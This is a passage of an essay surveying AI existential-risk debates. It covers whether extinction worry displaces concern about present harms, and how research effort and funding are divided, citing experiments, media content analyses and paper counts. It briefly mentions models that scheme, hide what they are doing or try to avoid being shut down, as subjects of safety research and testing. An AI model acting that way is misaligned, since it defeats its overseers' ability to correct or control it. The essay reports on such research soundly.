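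About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably pushed all the estimates up.

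Self-selection had a much larger effect than the talk. Before it began, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement.

A self-selected audience can still show that some people change their minds, because each person's second answer is compared with their first. But no comparison group attended a different talk, so the shift could partly reflect social pressure or answering the same question twice. The event is also a poor test of whether people avoid thinking about death, since anyone who does would not have attended.

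### Which way the error runs

Researchers could tell that people overestimated deaths from accidents by checking their estimates against death records. No such record exists for extinction by AI, so finding that people judge this risk by a faulty method does not show whether their estimates are too high or too low.

Inconsistent answers also don't show which answer is wrong. People who offer $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 have made a mistake, but they could be paying too much for the small flock or too little for the large one.

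Adding up the biases also does not show whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk, because nobody has measured how large each bias is for AI. Suppose that having no past case to recall halves people's estimates and that dread triples them. Their estimates would then be 50% too high. If dread raised them by only 50%, they would be 25% too low.

Yudkowsky ended his essay by warning critics to deal with the facts before diagnosing their opponents. He thought any uncomfortable truth would resemble some psychological error. He had reason to be careful, because he had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and later called this "complete gibberish".

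Overconfidence is common on all sides. In one set of experiments, people answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions with ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right number. About 20 of the correct answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. That result should worry anyone who is nearly certain that AI will, or won't, kill everyone.

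## Whether worry about existential risk displaces worry about present harms

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained in June 2023 that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, similarly called the fear of superintelligence mainly a distraction from corporate surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

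The claim that worry about existential risk displaces worry about present harms can mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or jobs. It can also mean that newspapers and parliaments give extinction risk space and time they would otherwise have given to present harms, or that foundations and governments fund extinction research with money they would otherwise have spent on present harms. Each could be true without the others. For example, a minister might drop a bill on facial recognition to make time for extinction risk, even though voters still want the bill.

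All three versions of the claim compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Trends alone cannot show whether displacement occurred, because concern about bias could rise after a wave of extinction warnings and still be lower than it would have been without them.

### A finite pool of worry

The theory behind the psychological version comes from research on climate attitudes. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can only worry so much, so their concern about the environment falls when another worry grows. The 2008 recession seemed to support it, as people with new economic worries began to doubt that climate change was real or serious.

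Even Covid-19 seems to have displaced little concern about climate change in the UK. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. The fourth measure, how serious it was for them and their families, fell by an average of only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

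People wrote about climate change much less during the Covid pandemic but thought it just as serious. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of tweets sent from identifiable places in the UK in the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, too few to have halved the share by increasing the number of tweets. If AI works the same way, worry about existential risk is more likely to reduce the attention newspapers and parliaments give to present harms than to make people less worried about them.

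Evensen and colleagues note that climate protests and the Australian wildfires, which also fell between their two surveys, may have offset the effect of the pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

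A rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, predicts that worry about one threat spills over to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* sets out both hypotheses and a third possibility, that people in a crisis deliberately give slower dangers lower priority for a while. Spillover seems more likely between worries about AI than between worries about Covid-19 and the climate, because extinction and present harms would come from the same technology and often the same companies. For example, someone who hears that developers may lose control of AI has a new reason to distrust AI decisions on loan applications.

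### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether people's worry about existential risk displaces their worry about present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

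One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

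Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The February experiment measured capability, the May experiment likelihood and impact, and the June experiment all three. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with seeing no headlines. The P values allow for the number of comparisons, and by convention a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

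| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
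| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the last seven effects is negative, whereas all seven should be if extinction headlines displaced worry about present harms. The other six are positive, as affect generalisation would predict, though only the February result is statistically significant.

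The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that just missed significance. The June experiment, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of one per category, did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large displacement effect among Americans is unlikely. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so an effect among British people remains possible.

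In June, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though one of them is the end of humanity. This looks like another case of insensitivity to scale.

### What five headlines cannot show

Reading five headlines once is very little exposure compared with years of news. By February 2024, the control group had also lived through a year of public warnings about extinction. If those warnings had already displaced some worry about present harms, they would have done so in the control group too, and the experiment could not have detected it.

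People can rate two dangers highly at once, so a trade-off might appear only when they have to choose. Some voters, for example, call AI "very important" but leave it out of their top two issues. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in their first two experiments, but their published conclusion rests on the ratings.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. The best-known reply came from Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of extinction forecasts, who praised the paper and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems, which is about as much as the experiments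 can support.

Recent polls are consistent with her reading. Unprompted awareness of the extinction risk and concern about AI's environmental impact both rose sharply over roughly the same year. This does not rule out displacement, because the spread of data centres and a summer of bad news could have raised both. But any displacement was too weak to stop concern about a present harm from growing fast.

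### What the news covers

Extinction gets a small share of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 described at least one negative impact of AI.

| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
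| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could count under more than one heading. There were about 1,180 articles on existential risk, less than 3% of everything collected. The figures are approximate, because OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the articles and its labels often differed from those of human coders, and because paywalls kept many articles out of the sample. They still don't suggest that stories about existential risk had crowded out stories about jobs and discrimination in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The critics have a stronger case on the environment, which got about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk, though this was before data centres became an election issue.

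News outlets' politics affected which AI dangers people read about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used an existing catalogue of AI risks to sort news articles from six countries. About a fifth of the American articles covered the safety and failures of AI systems. In these articles, right-leaning outlets discussed mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems whose guardrails users could easily break.

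In Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). Articles about long-term risks increased modestly, and most articles made no central argument about risk. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, also found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

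The most recent count is in *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), which analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for CARMA, a company that monitors the media for corporate clients. It found that 67% of mentions of opportunities or risks were about opportunities, down from 72% in 2025. Loss of human oversight, the leading risk in 2025, had fallen behind cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance. Present harms therefore appear to have displaced a risk closely related to extinction, the opposite of what critics fear. However, loss of oversight is only a rough stand-in for existential risk, because it can also mean a bank letting software refuse loans unchecked.

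Attention to extinction also comes in bursts. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* assumed that the subject had faded since 2023. By September it was widely discussed again. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Jacob Coxon's resignation had spread so widely when earlier warnings had not. None of the content analyses covers the autumn of 2026, when extinction's share of coverage was probably well above the earlier figures.

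### What people search for

The surge in attention to existential risk in 2023 is a useful test because it began suddenly. Between March and May, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for a shutdown, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. If the surge had displaced interest in present harms, searches for them should have dropped.

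Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose after the surge. Interest in most leading critics and organisations concerned with present harms roughly held steady or rose, and several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. Estimates that control for general interest in AI are more mixed. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright, but a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

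These estimates are weak evidence. They depend on the assumption that only general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search, which is hard to believe when a single news story can mention both extinction and bias. Copyright is also a much wider subject than AI.

Later search data are easy to misread. *AI anxiety surges among Americans in 2025* reports that searches about control and regulation outnumbered those about jobs from January to October 2025, and concludes that Americans feared losing control of AI more than losing work. But the searches it counted as signs of worry included "is ai legal", which is more likely to come from a student writing an essay than from someone afraid of a superintelligence.

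### Influence over legislators and regulators

The critics' best argument concerns policymakers' attention and does not depend on public opinion. A legislature has time for only a few technology bills, and officials take advice from a small number of people. If those people talk mainly about extinction, rules on hiring software or facial recognition may wait, however much voters care about them. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. They feared that concern about extinction by AI would crowd out attention to climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, but the same reasoning applies equally to AI's present harms.

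Companies may also prefer to discuss existential risk, because rules about hypothetical future systems cost them less today than rules about products they already sell. When the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger posted a warning about extinction in September 2026, some people took it for fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios disagreed, since influential researchers had been saying similar things for years.

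The AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the clearest documented example of a shift in political attention. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, and that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle them. This division of labour is reasonable if the other bodies do their part, but it gave existential risk most of the time at the one meeting that world leaders attended.

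*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about risk limit what governments consider doing. Those who warn of extinction push for technical research and global containment, which leaves out the inequality and concentrated power that their opponents regard as the urgent problems. The paper gives a plausible account of how attention could shift, but doesn't measure whether it did.

American policy in 2023 does not fit the critics' account well. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most advanced models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", but she then called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced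 bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference during the same months, although bills are much easier to introduce than to pass. Private donors also remained interested in present harms, and ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on them that November.

A House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Its examples included cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. The committee still accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

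To prove displacement in politics, critics would need a case in which lawmakers dropped or weakened a rule against a present harm because they had turned their attention to extinction risk. The examples above include a crowded agenda at one summit, but no such case.

### When both concerns support the same rules

Many rules would help with both existential risk and present harms. A law that makes developers test their models before release can require tests for discriminatory answers and for attempts to avoid being shut down. Independent audits and legal liability also help with both. Narayanan thinks the two camps have helped each other since the 2023 executive order, although they are generally unwilling to work together. Both camps lost when Donald Trump rescinded the order, which had provisions on bias and on advanced models.

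The two concerns sometimes call for opposite policies. Once a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, so people who fear catastrophe often want to restrict such releases, while people who fear that a few companies will control AI often want more of them. Shared support for audits will not settle that dispute. Because the two sides disagree about what the rules should say, the conflict would remain even if politicians had unlimited time for both subjects.

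### Displacement by enthusiasm for narrow AI

The reverse claim is that good news about AI in medicine, logistics or climate work makes people neglect the danger from general AI. This could happen because people tend to like useful technologies and so judge them safer, or because stories about cancer scans leave less room for coverage of the danger.

The second route looks unlikely, because such stories get little coverage. In Sanchis's figures, healthcare and life sciences account for about 5% of the coverage of AI's uses, both in 2025 and in the first half of 2026, far behind office automation and data analysis. However, Piper and Pearman's *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, found that North American stories involving healthcare were more positive than most, while those involving politics were the most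 negative.

Business news competes for attention more strongly than medical news does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which described AI coverage as largely positive and focused on economics. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, harmful incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. Stories about products, investment and productivity may therefore crowd out coverage of both extinction risk and present harms.

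Nobody appears to have tested whether enthusiasm for narrow AI lowers concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi came closest when they had one group read headlines about the benefits of AI in general, but their article gives no effect sizes for that group. Their data are public, so anyone could check whether that group rated existential risks lower than the control group did. A proper test would give some people an article about the Swedish breast-screening trial, others an article about a chatbot's successes, and the rest nothing about AI, then ask all of them to rank extinction against other concerns.

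## How research effort is divided

AI safety research made up about 2% of all AI research between 2018 and 2023, under a broad definition that includes work on fairness and reliability. Under a strict definition that covers only dangers from advanced general systems, the share was unexpectedly higher, at 8.3% of the papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026.

### The broad count

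The 2% figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew by 312% in that time.

ETO counts an article if it is mainly about making AI systems do their job in real use with few harmful side effects. This includes research on robustness, bias, alignment with human values, and ways of explaining a model's outputs. It excludes most work on privacy, much work on public policy, and indirect harms, such as the possibility that widespread AI eventually destabilises some kinds of government. So even this broad definition misses some research on existential risk, including work on how people might gradually hand over control.

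ETO's *Documentation* explains how the count works:

1. ETO merges five databases into a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles and removes duplicates.
2. A model reads the English titles and abstracts and picks out the articles about AI.
3. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and mark each one as safety research or not.
4. They write 83 rough rules for guessing the answer, most of them based on keywords, and apply them to these articles and 15,000 unmarked ones.
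5. They train a classifier on the guesses and run it on all the AI articles.

When two people marked the same article, they agreed 75% of the time. In tests, 73.1% of the articles that the classifier flagged really were safety research, and it found 79.8% of those it should have found. If these rates held for the whole collection, the true total would be

45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 41,000

Even 41,000 is probably too high. Some of the test articles came from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety research was probably more common among them than in AI research as a whole. When safety research is rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the results.

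Much AI safety research has little to do with extinction. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning (an attacker corrupting the examples a model learns from) among the field's prominent, fast-growing topics. All three matter for ordinary software, such as a program that scores loan applications.

### The strict count

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives these results:

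| Year | Safety's share | Strict safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

ETO and the conference count use different definitions. ETO would count a paper on racial bias in a chatbot as safety research, but the conference count would normally put it under ethics. ETO would also count a paper explaining why a system flagged a tumour on a scan, which the conference count would put under reliability. ETO might leave out a plan for regulating superintelligence, while the conference count might include it under its policy category.

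*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar strict definition for 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share was 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, very close to the figures in the table. Both counts used DeepSeek models to classify papers by title and abstract, so they may agree partly because they share the same mistakes. Silva also ran a sample through a model from a different company. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when classifying them as about safety or ethics at all, but on only 85% when classifying whether that concern was central enough to count.

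### Why the strict definition gives the larger share

From 2019 to 2023, the same years as ETO's 2% figure, 215 of the 22,661 papers accepted by the three conferences were about safety in the strict sense. That is 0.9%, less than half of ETO's share. The 8.3% figure covers only 2026, after two years of rapid growth in the number of safety papers.

Safety's share of AI research has also risen in ETO's data. The newer figures cover 2019 to 2024 by country. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 altogether. ETO also lists 459,932 AI articles of all kinds with Chinese authors, 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. Safety, broadly defined, therefore accounts for about 3% of AI articles. Between the two counts, ETO dropped a source that supplied about 7% of its publications, but its *Announcing MAC and Tool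 Updates* reports little effect on overall totals.

The shares also differ because ETO divides by AI articles of every kind, including work on crops, power grids and X-rays. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, 32% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 were about computer vision and 15% were about robotics. The three conferences mainly publish general machine-learning methods, so they are a likely place to find work on the safety of large models. They accepted 585 strict safety papers between 2019 and 2024, or 1.9% of their 31,566 papers. The same 585 papers would be 0.03% of ETO's 1.84 million AI articles, though that figure is too low because researchers also publish safety work elsewhere.

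The share is higher again in a narrower set of papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined only generative AI papers published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers, or 12.5%, as safety and reliability research. Their definition was broad, so the figure is a poor measure of work on existential risk. It mostly shows that the institutions working most closely with large models devote a larger share of their papers to the models' faults than the rest of the field does.

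### How much bears on existential risk

The strict conference papers are mostly about understanding, training and attacking models:

| Subject | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
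| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems more capable than their supervisors | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could do serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch models for bad behaviour in use | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Find out whether models hide what they are doing | 34 |
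| Control | Limit the harm that a hostile model could do | 9 |
| Seven other subjects | Various aims, including the safety of groups of AI systems (45 papers), policy and biorisk | 116 |

Language models judge a paper's relevance to existential risk poorly, and even people's judgements can conflict, so the count does not include a score for it. A narrow definition would include only the papers on scheming, control, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk, which total 101, or 4.3% of the safety papers and 0.2% of all papers at the three conferences. A broad definition would include all 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of all papers. Silva found only 28 papers on the same four subjects out of 2,182, though that count stopped in 2025.

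The share of AI research that addresses existential risk is between 0.2% and 4.2%, depending mostly on how one counts interpretability and alignment training, which together supply nearly half of the safety papers. Both bear on the usual argument for existential risk. Alignment training tries to stop a system from learning a goal its developers did not intend, and interpretability might reveal such a goal before the system acts on it. But alignment training also makes chatbots polite and useful, so companies would pay for it even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. Silva's rules also count general interpretability work as safety research, even when it studies only a toy model. The true share is therefore somewhere between the two figures, but nobody has read the papers closely enough to settle on a number.

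Most of the growth in safety papers comes from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the papers' full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text (16%) had one. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

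Safety papers from groups with no links to safety organisations could mean that ordinary machine-learning researchers have taken up the problem, which would count against the complaint that people who work with AI ignore it. They could also mean that "safety" now covers routine work on making chatbots harder to trick. Readers can't tell which from the organisations' names, since a university group without such links may study deception, and a safety organisation may study something of mainly commercial interest.

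### Safety and ethics papers

Published research gives little support to the claim that concern about advanced AI displaces work on present harms. At the ten conferences Silva studied, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and from 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers. Safety papers increased faster and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers might have increased more without competition from safety research.

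Silva criticizes what safety researchers study. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, under which most work on social bias counts as ethics.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that, of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, 2,874 were on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

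### Medicine, logistics and climate work

Of the three fields, only medicine has an article count that can be compared with ETO's count of AI safety research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10% of all AI research and about three and a half times the number of safety articles, broadly defined.

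The gap would be much wider if only strict safety research counted, but nobody has measured that gap across the whole literature. Medicine would lead by about 10 to 1 if one in three of ETO's 56,000 safety articles met the strict definition, and by about 35 to 1 if one in ten did. Some articles are probably counted as both medicine and safety, such as a study of why a cancer-detection system fails on scans from a different hospital.

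No comparable count seems to exist for logistics or for climate and weather science. ETO's closest topic to logistics is autonomy, with about 23,000 articles. That topic covers self-driving technology and systems that work together, but it might exclude papers on planning delivery routes, and many of the vehicles carry passengers rather than goods.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) measures how much of each field's research uses AI. The study started with 227 million scholarly works. A language model extracted the sentences describing methods from each abstract, then listed the methods and marked each as AI or not. This separates papers that use AI from those that only discuss it. The study's percentages in the table show how many of the papers that report any method in a field use AI, so they cannot be compared directly with shares of AI research.

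| Research | What counts | Years | Papers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, broad | Robustness, bias, explanation, alignment and similar work | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% of AI articles | ETO |
| AI safety, broad | The same | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | About 3% of AI articles | ETO |
| AI safety, strict | Dangers from advanced general systems | 2019–2024 | 585 | 1.9% of papers at three conferences | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
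| AI safety, strict | The same | 2026 | 999 | 8.3% of papers at two conferences | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
| Medicine | AI articles with a medical application | 2019–2024 | Nearly 200,000 | About 10% of AI articles | ETO |
| Medicine | Health science papers that use AI | 2024 | | 3.8% of the field | Castro-Torres and colleagues |
| Logistics (nearest topic) | Self-driving and multi-agent systems | 2019–2024 | About 23,000 | About 1% of AI articles | ETO |
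| Logistics (nearest field) | Business, management and accounting papers that use AI | 2024 | | 5.7% of the field | Castro-Torres and colleagues |
| Climate and weather (nearest field) | Physical science and engineering papers that use AI | 2024 | | 10.7% of the field | Castro-Torres and colleagues |

The 10.7% figure is a poor guide to AI use in climate science because its category includes computer science, where 23.5% of papers use AI. The business figure is also a poor guide to AI use in logistics because it includes accounting and marketing.

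Medicine's lead does not by itself show that safety is neglected. Medicine has thousands of diseases to study, and a fair division of effort depends on what another paper on each subject would achieve. Paper counts also do not measure influence. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

### What publication counts miss

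Much of the most relevant research takes place inside AI companies, which choose what to publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to measure their priorities. Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not searched.

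Safety's share of AI companies' published research may be higher than its share of their actual research, because the companies appear more willing to publish safety work than work that would help rivals improve their best models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers its safety share relative to its competitors but doesn't show that it cares less about safety. Some safety findings stay private too. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep research internal, so outsiders cannot tell how far safety's published share is from its actual share.

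The three-conference counts are too low because they exclude preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where safety researchers put much of their work. The 34 conference papers on scheming and the nine on control may therefore be a small part of the research on those subjects. Wider searches can also miss papers. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank, counted company safety papers by looking for keywords in titles and for links on company websites, and later acknowledged that they had missed papers with neither.

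Medical counts, by contrast, overstate how much effort goes into developing narrow AI. A hospital that buys a scan-reading system and tests it on its own patients may publish an article on AI in medicine without developing any AI. Such studies are valuable, as the Swedish breast-screening trial shows, but they take the time of doctors and statisticians rather than AI developers.

Other medical papers use AI without mentioning it in the abstract. Castro-Torres and colleagues compared abstracts with full texts for about 348,000 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*. In the medical sciences, they identified AI use in 1.5% of articles from the abstracts and in 4.5% from the full texts. They doubt that AI is as common elsewhere as the full texts suggest, because the journal favours quantitative studies and they did not check the full-text method for false positives. Even so, counts based on abstracts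 probably miss much routine use.

### How many people do the work

The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* estimates that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety research in 2022, and 1,100 in 2025. The estimate covers organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many people at universities and large companies. The page cites the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which includes these people and estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks.

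Counting authors gives a larger number but includes people less closely connected to the field. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people whose papers in their collection were all about safety, but only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper. Most of the others may have been students, or specialists in another subject who helped with a single project. The count also includes people who work on robustness and explanation, so not everyone in it studies advanced general systems.

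There seems to be no headcount with a stated method for people who work on AI in medicine, logistics or climate science. Judging by publications, the medical group appears to be much larger than the safety group. Researchers at Harvard University contributed to 2,397 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *AI + medicine*. Over eight years, the three machine-learning conferences accepted slightly fewer strict safety papers from researchers worldwide. Anyone doing a headcount would first have to decide whether to include people such as radiologists who work part-time testing software built by others.

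## How money is divided

Investors put $344.7 billion into private AI companies in 2025. In the same year, philanthropic funders gave between about $0.2 billion and $0.6 billion to make advanced AI safer, depending on the estimate. Most of the private investment, however, did not go to narrow AI in medicine, logistics or climate work.

Three kinds of AI funding are worth separating: money to build general AI, money for narrow uses of AI, and money to reduce the risks of general AI. Money to build general AI is not safety funding, and it may raise the risks by bringing powerful systems sooner.

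### What investors pay for

Stanford HAI uses figures from Quid, a database of deals such as venture capital rounds. The table shows the categories closest to medicine, logistics and climate work, and the largest category overall.

| Category | Private AI investment, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 41.6% |
| Medical and healthcare | $11.8 billion | 3.4% |
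| Pharmaceutical | $10.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Autonomous vehicles | $7.9 billion | 2.3% |
| Robotics | $7.8 billion | 2.3% |
| Energy management | $4.6 billion | 1.3% |
| Drones | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |

Medicine, pharmaceuticals, autonomous vehicles and energy management together got $34.9 billion, about a tenth of the total. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in one funding round that year. Investors therefore strongly prefer general AI, contrary to the claim that narrow AI gets the attention general AI should get. But they are funding its development, and the claim is about attention to its risks.

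The infrastructure and models category is a poor measure of the money for general AI because it mixes different kinds of company. It could include a data-centre builder, a chatbot developer and a start-up that helps companies comply with AI rules. It could also include a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, so some of the money may be for safety. Stanford HAI warns against treating the category as a precise measure of any one of its parts.

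Investment in generative AI, another rough measure of the money for general AI, came to $170.9 billion. That is $27.7 billion more than the whole infrastructure and models category, so at least that much must be in other categories. Some of it probably went to companies that sell note-taking software to hospitals and are counted as medical. The robotics figure probably includes money for general AI too, such as the $600 million that Physical Intelligence raised to build general-purpose "brains" for robots.

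The index has no separate categories for logistics or climate work. The closest to logistics are autonomous vehicles, robotics and drones, which together received $17.2 billion, but that sum probably includes driverless taxis and factory robots and leaves out route-planning software like ORION. The closest to climate work is energy management, which presumably leaves out weather forecasting. Some of the missing money may be in the roughly $36 billion that falls outside the index's 25 categories, if each deal counts only once. Companies' announcements don't separate logistics either. In December 2025, Amazon promised a single sum of more than $35 billion by 2030 to expand "AI and logistics" in India.

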